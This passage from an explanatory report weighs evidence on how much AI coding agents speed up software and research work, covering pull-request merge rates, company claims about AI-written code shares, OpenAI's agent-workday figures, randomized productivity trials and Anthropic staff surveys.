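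Acceptance also depends on the task and the project. Projects accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes, and across agents they accepted maintenance work more often than changes to what the software does. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The more accepting projects may be less strict, or their members may have learned which tasks to give an agent.

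Agent pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that many fail because reviewers abandon them or somebody else has already submitted the same change. Project owners can also merge their own agent's work, so a merge doesn't always mean that anyone reviewed the code.

The data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come closest to showing how much revision raises the merge rate. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 of its pull requests in 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, but only about 46% as first submitted (54.9% of those merged). Reviewers in a hurry might have accepted some of the others unchanged, but the difference suggests that METR's one-attempt rule matters a great deal. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that Claude Code's pull requests were merged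 less often than human ones by the same authors in the same projects.

### What would happen to the 44%?

It is tempting to use METR's results to convert o3's 44% into a merge rate. Before the adjustment for human patches, METR's merge rates were about a third to a half of the pass rates:

44% × 1/3 ≈ 15%

44% × 1/2 = 22%

On this calculation, OpenAI's reviewers would accept 15% to 22% of o3's attempts as submitted. Dividing by METR's 68% baseline gives an adjusted rate of 22% to 32%. Using the August 2025 study's merge rate instead would give 0% (44% × 0), since none of its four passing attempts was mergeable.

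The two studies' results differ so much because the ratio depends on the code and the reviewers. Within the maintainer study, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Both are mature public libraries that many other programs depend on. Reviewers at OpenAI might be more relaxed about a throwaway script for one experiment, and much stricter about code that could ruin an expensive training run.

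The ratio also depends on the model. METR didn't test o3, and GPT-5, the only OpenAI model it tested, had more code quality problems than the Anthropic models.

OpenAI's hidden tests also differ from SWE-bench's in that people wrote them for the evaluation instead of taking them from the original pull requests. If these tests are thorough, a larger share of the passing code would be fit to merge than on SWE-bench. If they are too strict, some of the 56% of attempts that failed would have been acceptable, and multiplying the 44% pass rate by a ratio below one leaves those attempts out.

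OpenAI could measure the ratio for its own code by having its engineers review an unlabeled mix of o3's patches, both passing and failing, and the original human changes. It could then let o3 respond to their comments, which METR did not allow.

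## What the labs' own records say about merged code

While METR was asking maintainers whether they would accept models' patches, AI companies were already merging large amounts of model-written code into their own systems. Most of the figures they publish are for the share of code that models wrote. Unlike pass rates, these shares include code that took several attempts and a lot of help.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), gave investors an early figure in October 2024, and Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) gave one about three times as high eighteen months later. Anthropic's figures come from remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and from two company publications, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* and *When AI builds itself*. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at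 Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported individual engineers' claims about their own code.

| Date | Source | Wording | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers "reviewed and accepted" | Unit not defined |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic" | Unit not defined |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Unit not defined |
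| January 2026 | Anthropic | "70–90% of code is now being written with Claude Code assistance" | Code that Claude Code helped with |
| January 2026 | Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, in Nolan | AI writes "100% of their code" | Each engineer's own code |
| April 2026 | Google | "75% of all new code", "approved by engineers" | Unit not defined |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Lines merged to production |

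Only the last row has a clear unit. The OpenAI claim covers a few people. OpenAI's September 2026 report on how its research staff use agents, *Research acceleration*, gives no share of merged code.

Google's figures cover the whole company, including Search, Maps and advertising, so they are weak evidence about the research engineers at Google DeepMind. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts the AI-generated share of new code at around 30% in 2025, before it reached 50% that fall. What AI contributed probably changed over that period. By April 2026, Google described its engineers as directing autonomous agents, but the share counts a whole file written by an agent in the same way as the completion of a line an engineer had started typing. Meta was aiming for a similar share by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's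 new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Of the three labs, only Google states alongside its figures that engineers approved the code, though approval can mean anything from a careful reading to a quick click. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but doesn't say what share of merged code a person has read.

### One week's code, counted several ways

Suppose Ines's team merges ten pull requests in a week. One adds a 5,000-line file of test cases that a model generated. People wrote the other nine by hand, at 100 lines each. Counted by lines, the AI share is

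5,000 / (5,000 + 900) ≈ 85%

The share is 1/10, or 10%, when counted by pull requests. If each human change had three commits and the generated file had one, the share by commits would be 1/28, or about 4%. All three figures are correct.

The next week, people merge another nine changes of the same size, and the model generates two files instead of one. The AI share by lines rises to 92%, although people wrote as much code as before. A rising share can therefore mean that models are taking over work from people or adding work nobody used to do. In practice it is usually some of both, and the share alone doesn't measure how much of each.

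Companies also have to decide how to count help that falls short of writing the code. Anthropic's January 2026 range of 70% to 90% refers to code written with "assistance". Anthropic gave the range when announcing a tool that lets customers measure the same thing for their own teams. The tool compares records of Claude Code sessions with the code that engineers later submit, and counts code as assisted only when there is strong evidence that Claude Code was involved. That should prevent some false matches. Even so, an engineer who rewrote half of a function that Claude had drafted could reasonably call the result assisted but would hesitate to say that Claude wrote it.

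### Was AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code?

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. That October, he told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Many news reports left out this qualification.

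Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the claim the same month and concluded that the prediction had failed. He read the prediction generously, as applying only to Anthropic, and counted mainly merged code. On that basis, AI wrote around 90% of the lines on a minority of teams and more like 50% across the company. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run once and thrown away.

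These estimates rest on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them any more easily than Amodei's. But the analysis explains how people at the same company could honestly give such different numbers. Engineers were quickest to hand over throwaway scripts to AI, so including those scripts raises the share a lot.

Greenblatt also thought that AI writing 90% of the code would be less impressive than it sounded, and guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as productive. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that Amodei had said teams were roughly ten times as productive, and that a company in this position would still need as many engineers, or more. A tenfold gain would follow if engineers wrote as many lines by hand as before, Claude added nine more for each of those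 lines, and every line was equally valuable. Anthropic's staff had reported an average productivity gain of 50% two months earlier.

Extra code could be good and still matter little, like a third set of tests for a function that already works. AI could therefore write 90% of the merged code and produce less than a twofold gain without any collapse in quality. One reader on Redwood Research's site argued instead that so small a gain would mean quality had collapsed, and would have been surprised by anything below fourfold.

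Forum readers discussing *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* made similar points. One had seen small changes in which comments, error handling and tests took up five times as many lines as the working code. Another reported that Claude Code wrote over 90% of their lines but did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time. A third pointed out that a company could reach 90% if AI wrote nine simple web applications and people wrote one codebase containing its most valuable algorithms. A developer with more than 20 years of experience doubted that even 50% was possible, while another reader said they had probably passed that level months before.

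Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain how it had measured it. Anthropic did so in June 2026, reporting a share of more than 80% for May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. In a footnote, it explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code, which is close to what Greenblatt had suspected.

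Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, and because some of the remaining lines came from neither Claude nor a person. Software teams often merge files generated by ordinary programs. Suppose that out of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, an ordinary program generated 10 and people wrote 8. Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines, but 91% of the lines written by Claude or people.

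This makes it hard to say when, or whether, the original prediction came true. Greenblatt expected AI to write 90% of merged code about 9 to 15 months after Amodei's statement (between December 2025 and June 2026). If the mix was similar to the example's, Anthropic reached 90% within that period. Its raw figure may still have been a few percentage points short in May.

Claims that AI writes 100% of someone's code are easier to believe but harder to generalize from. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, had not written code by hand in eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Someone in his job has unusually strong reasons to use the tool for everything, including to find out where it fails.

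### What Anthropic's staff handed over in 2025

The 50% gain comes from a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers in August 2025, reported in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic also interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions from February and August.

When Anthropic's engineering organization adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%, equivalent to going from three a week to five. The study doesn't give the actual numbers, and it had no comparison group of engineers working without the tool. Better models, new colleagues and a habit of splitting work into smaller pull requests could all have contributed. Anthropic reported the same 67% in January 2026, which suggests it was repeating the earlier measurement.

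Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. One in seven said it had more than doubled their productivity. Anthropic treats the 50% from respondents' own estimates and the 67% from a count of accepted changes as rough support for each other, though they measure different things.

The survey has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation, and the rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. The answers weren't anonymous, and the first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the employee's name. Respondents also had to recall how much they used AI twelve months earlier, with answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so the growth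 from 28% to 59% is much less precise than it looks.

More than half of the engineers and researchers surveyed said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. Some took this to mean work that needed no checking, while others allowed for light oversight. Yet Greenblatt estimated that Claude was writing perhaps half of the company's merged lines in the same period. On the work they could not fully delegate, respondents spent much of their time going back and forth with Claude and checking its output.

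The tasks that the engineers delegated resembled a replay test in several ways. They preferred to hand over work that was self-contained and easy to check, or that was boring or didn't need high-quality code. They usually kept design decisions and anything that required knowledge of how the organization worked. One engineer called this the "cold start problem", because Claude didn't know what the engineer already knew about the team's code, and explaining it could take longer than doing the job. In a replay test, the people who write the prompt have already explained that context.

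Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Assume that their output rose from 100 units to 150 and that the other percentages apply to output as well. The new work then comes to

150 × 0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 24 units

or about half of the increase. It included dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and small repairs that engineers had been putting off. The pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model, used Claude Code to run many additional experiments. Some of this new work may have been very valuable, but on average it was presumably worth less than the work that people had already considered worth doing by hand.

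Some people reported spending considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Others said they spent longer because they kept going on problems they would previously have abandoned.

The session records show Claude Code working more independently over time. Between February and August, its longest run of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21 on average, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of its uses, and design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. These percentages are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much more of each kind of work Anthropic did in total.

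### Eight times as many lines

By mid-2026 Anthropic was reporting that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Output had stayed flat through the company's first four years, then began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. Kwa (2026) lists the multiple as 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute.

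Lines of code grew faster than pull requests. If the 2.5-fold increase in lines and the 67% increase in pull requests applied to the same people over the same period, the average pull request grew by about half (2.5 / 1.67 ≈ 1.5). Engineers might have been making larger changes, or Claude might have been using more lines for the same changes.

Anthropic describes the eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tries to work out how large the overstatement could be. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, ten developers had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 leaves

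8 / 1.83 ≈ 4.4

times as much code as before. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the multiple stood at 2.5, and in Kwa's experience the newer models aren't much wordier than the ones they replaced.

Code that does something new but barely useful is harder to correct for. Kwa gives examples from METR that nobody would have written by hand, such as a web page for watching agents at work, a diagram of the dependencies among all of a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. In a March 2026 poll, the company's research staff estimated a factor of about four.

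The eightfold increase is also an average over everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, although Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer". Suppose ten engineers each merge 100 lines a day. If one of them starts merging 7,100 and the other nine don't change, the average rises eightfold while the typical engineer's output stays the same. The real distribution can't be that extreme, because many people at Anthropic report large gains, but a few heavy users could account for much of the rise.

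Commit counts are no better as a measure of useful work. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or roughly 14 billion a year. The amount of useful work done by the world's programmers is unlikely to have grown fourteenfold in that time.

Results are more convincing than the volume of code, and Anthropic gives one good example. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. That estimate is easy to doubt, and in practice nobody would have spent four years on the job, but the drop in errors is a real improvement regardless of how many lines the fixes contained.

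Google has also reported that agents and engineers together completed a complicated code migration in a sixth of the time that engineers alone would have needed a year earlier. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year reorganization of its code in three months. He did not update the 75% share on the call. Both projects involve changing existing code in a systematic way, which suits AI unusually well, and the Chrome figure was still a forecast. They may also be unrepresentative, since Google has thousands of projects from which to pick impressive examples.

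More code also means more to review. At Anthropic, a Claude-based reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Human review has become a bottleneck, which indicates that people still do a substantial amount of it.

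Anthropic employees disagree about whether Claude's code is good enough. Many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. Nobody outside the company has run a blind review of its merged code like the one METR ran with open-source maintainers.

### What OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure

OpenAI's September 2026 report measures agents' working time instead of code. By mid-August, the agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. As recently as May, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI counts staff who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, and its data cover most but not all use of coding agents.

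Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that OpenAI's figure amounts to 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, spread over many agents working at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, opened a news report by describing this as more than three days of "research output" for each day that human researchers worked, but OpenAI had not claimed that.

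Suppose Ines sets four agents to work on the repeated documents one evening, and each runs for six hours. Together they use 24 hours, or three agent-workdays. Three settle on the wrong cause and the fourth writes the sixty-line fix. The total would still be three agent-workdays if all four had failed, or if all four had written the same fix. It would fall by half if OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work twice as fast. The report also doesn't explain whether the time an agent spends waiting for an experiment to finish counts toward the total.

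Spending has similar problems. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) noticed that the median had stayed around $150 to $165 into July before rising sharply, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase could reflect a more expensive model. The gap between the median and the heaviest users also shows how unevenly staff had adopted AI.

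Experiment counts measure research more directly than running time does. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI cautions that its supply of computing power had also grown significantly. If a shortage of chips was limiting experiments, a lab that doubles its chips can run twice as many per person without any help from AI, as long as its staff and the size of a typical experiment stay the same. OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects. To do so, it would need to know, for instance, whether the researchers who used agents most had increased their experiments more than colleagues with the same access to chips.

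Some indirect evidence suggests that the agents were solving real problems. Posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other staffed channel where the questions had gone instead. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. If the agents' advice had been useless, researchers would probably have gone back to asking their colleagues.

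OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention.

That result applies only to successes. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% of the tasks without help. An intervention could be anything from answering a simple question to pointing out that the whole approach was wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how much work was left to humans. It does help explain how a model can write most of a lab's code without being able to do most of the work alone. Nobody steps in during a pull-request replay test, so an attempt that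 needed one sentence of correction fails.

Anthropic's result looks much better than OpenAI's, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents needed less help. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in Anthropic's most open-ended category of tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. That standard is stricter than OpenAI's, but Claude also judged whether sessions met it. The two companies also sorted tasks differently, and an open-ended problem isn't necessarily a long one.

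Neither company describes its models as setting the direction of research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence by itself, because a decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while the code for the next one may take thousands of words. Anthropic tested judgment more directly, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude Code. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session had turned out compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

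Anthropic had deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model's advice would have avoided some poor choices but given up many sound ones.

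## Trials and staff surveys of productivity

Anthropic's count of merged lines and OpenAI's count of agent-workdays describe work that people did with AI, but don't show how much the same people would have finished without it. Researchers call the difference between these two amounts uplift, and measuring it requires a comparison with work done without AI.

Comparing the tasks that a lab's engineers do with AI to those they do by hand can be misleading, because the engineers choose which tasks to give the model. Suppose Ines has ten tasks that would each take her an hour and ten that would each take four hours. She gives the short ones to a model because they are easy to describe, and cleaning up after it makes each of them take 66 minutes instead of 60. Her records now show an average of 1.1 hours for tasks with AI and 4 hours for tasks without. AI appears to have cut her time per task by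 almost three-quarters, but it made the short tasks take 10% longer. If she had given the model only the problems she was stuck on, her records would have made AI look less helpful than it was.

Random assignment solves this. If a coin flip decides which tasks Ines may use AI for, both groups should contain a similar mix of short and long ones. One group can still be harder by chance, but that difference tends to shrink as the number of tasks grows, which wouldn't happen if Ines chose when to use AI based on her preferences.

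### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

In the best-known trial of this kind, METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

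The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On 136 of them, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted pull requests to their projects as usual, made the changes that reviewers asked for, and reported their total time. This time therefore included all the work needed to make the code good enough for the project, not just to pass tests.

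METR defined the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number would mean that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages were even further apart, at 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this.

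Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, and predicted cuts of 39% (economists) and 38% (machine-learning experts). The developers could still predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

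Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Waiting took up about 4% of their time, so even with instant answers the tasks would have taken roughly 14% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.96 ≈ 1.14).

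### Objections to the trial

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

Inexperience with the tools may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it. These are comparisons within a group of 16 people, and METR warns against relying on any one of them. They also don't show what several hundred hours of practice would do.

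The developers may have used AI more than they normally would because they knew the study was about AI. Those who said they had used it more were slowed down about as much as those who reported normal use.

Another possibility is that the developers got more done in the extra time. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of forecast work, and some of those lines could have been useful tests or features. The evidence is mixed. If larger tasks caused the slowdown, the developers who noticed their tasks growing should have slowed down most, but they slowed down less than the others. The quality of the pull requests also looked similar with and without AI. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, a benefit that completion times don't measure.

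METR largely accepts the objection that the programmers and their code were unusual. The slowdown was larger on the issues that developers knew best, and developers complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. METR doesn't claim that AI slows down most programmers, and it considers the result compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

The objection that has held up best is that the tools were already outdated by the time people read the results. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that such studies lag far behind current AI. METR had said from the start that better models might speed up the same developers on the same projects, and within months it was running a second trial to test this.

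### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

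Even so, the estimates had moved in AI's favor. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result would have been conclusive even if the trial had gone perfectly.

Random assignment can only balance the tasks that developers submit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

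Suppose Ines has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. Her average saving would be 34%. If she is unwilling to do the last three by hand and leaves them out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%. Even with fair coin flips, the trial would cover only the tasks on which AI saves the least time.

Other problems probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working by hand look quicker than it was. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with the restriction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they didn't know how many hours to report.

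For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI was helping these developers. It thinks developers were probably getting more help in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, or assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would probably drive away more of those who rely on AI most.

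A small METR study from the same month has the opposite bias. METR (2026) used records of how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate that the tool sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. As in Ines's records, these were tasks that people had chosen to give to an agent. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower.

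METR's current result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimates how quickly Anthropic's models are improving instead of timing the company's engineers. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

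The doubling does not update the 19% slowdown, because engineers' speed and the pace of AI progress can change separately. But it is strong enough evidence that the 2025 trial is no longer a good basis for arguing that AI slows down the labs.

### The trials that found gains

Companies had run larger trials before METR's and found that AI helped. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams early access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week.

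That figure depends on a correction for the many developers who ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, which avoided the selection problem, since the people who signed up might have been busier or keener to begin with. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the gain per user. For example, if an offer raises average output by 10% and leads 40% of developers to use the tool, the gain per user is 25%, assuming that the offer did nothing for those who ignored it.

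Scaling up the difference also scales up its standard error, which is about 10 points for the 26% estimate, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

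Microsoft's developers had been completing an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27% gain is about one more a month. It is hard to say whether they did more work or split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues raise this objection to earlier trials of the same kind, and they set the tasks in advance to avoid the problem. Cui and colleagues reply that the size of a pull request tends to stay stable within a company. They also found no sign of worse code at Microsoft, where reviewers became somewhat more likely to approve it. At Accenture, though, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by about 17%.

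Google's trial avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a message-logging service to a set of ten files (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). None of the engineers had seen the code before, so much of the task was finding their way around it. One group could use three AI features in Google's code editor, including autocomplete and a tool that edited code on request, while the other had to turn them off. Everyone worked until their code passed all the tests, and the group with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide.

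| Trial | Developers | AI tools | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 at three companies | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 at Google, on unfamiliar code | Google's editor features, summer 2024 | Time on one set task | About 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 in open source, on code they knew well | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Time on their own tasks | 19% more |
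| METR, returning developers | 10 of the same 16 | Tools from August 2025 on | Time on their own tasks | 18% less |
| METR, new developers | 47 in open source | Tools from August 2025 on | Time on their own tasks | 4% less |

The developers' knowledge of the code probably explains much of the disagreement. Google's engineers were new to the files, so an assistant that could fill in the details saved them some searching, while METR's developers already knew where everything was. Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced developers, which fits this explanation.

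The standard for finished work differed too. Google's engineers could stop when the tests passed, while METR's had to satisfy reviewers on demanding projects. METR later reviewed agents' code and found that a good deal of work can remain after the tests pass.

Better tools can't explain why the older trials, with Copilot and Google's editor, found gains and METR's first trial found a loss, since METR's developers had the newest models of the three. But all three trials are now out of date as evidence about current tools. An autocomplete tool finishes a line or a function, while the agents that lab staff used in 2026 could work alone for hours.

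Pooling the studies doesn't help much, because they are so different that an average wouldn't describe any particular group of programmers, least of all the staff of an AI lab. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomized. They range from laboratory exercises to counts of activity in thousands of open-source projects, and six used Copilot.

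### What Anthropic asks its staff

None of these trials studied research engineers at a frontier lab using the lab's latest models. The published evidence on uplift for those engineers comes mostly from surveys. Anthropic runs such surveys before releasing major models and reports the results in its system cards.

It has asked respondents how much more productive the model makes them and whether it could replace a junior researcher. The second question corresponds to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for automating an entry-level research job.

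In November 2025, Anthropic asked fewer than 20 of its heaviest Claude Code users how much Claude Opus 4.5 increased their productivity. The median answer was a twofold increase, and the mean was more than threefold. Anthropic's larger internal study three months earlier had found an average gain of 50%. Claude had improved in the meantime, but heavy users are also the most likely to report large gains.

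The February 2026 survey for Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other 15 was about 115%. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools.

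Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey to judge whether the model had reached the threshold. In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic also cited the results as evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with Anthropic's case for that conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and people are bad at answering such questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it was reassured by its own tests and by the lack of public reports of the model automating a key area of research in the months since its release. METR's *Updated Review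 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the survey itself.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if this was on the replacement question, the error barely changes the statistics. With a random sample, fifteen noes out of fifteen would still be compatible with up to 18% of the staff thinking yes, and sixteen out of sixteen with up to 17%. The mistake is more worrying as a sign of how carefully Anthropic had checked evidence it relied on so heavily.

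A deeper problem with the replacement question, which METR also raised, is that a model could greatly accelerate research long before it could replace anyone. Even if the model made every researcher at a lab three times as fast, all 16 respondents could still truthfully say that it could not replace a junior colleague.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that 130 people polled on its internal Slack put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. The larger sample reduces the influence of any one respondent but doesn't correct errors that most respondents share. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to give its own estimate of the true figure and explain it. Ideally, it adds, a third party would question employees, managers and leaders. The post's author would expect powerful AI to arrive radically sooner if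 the fourfold gain were real.

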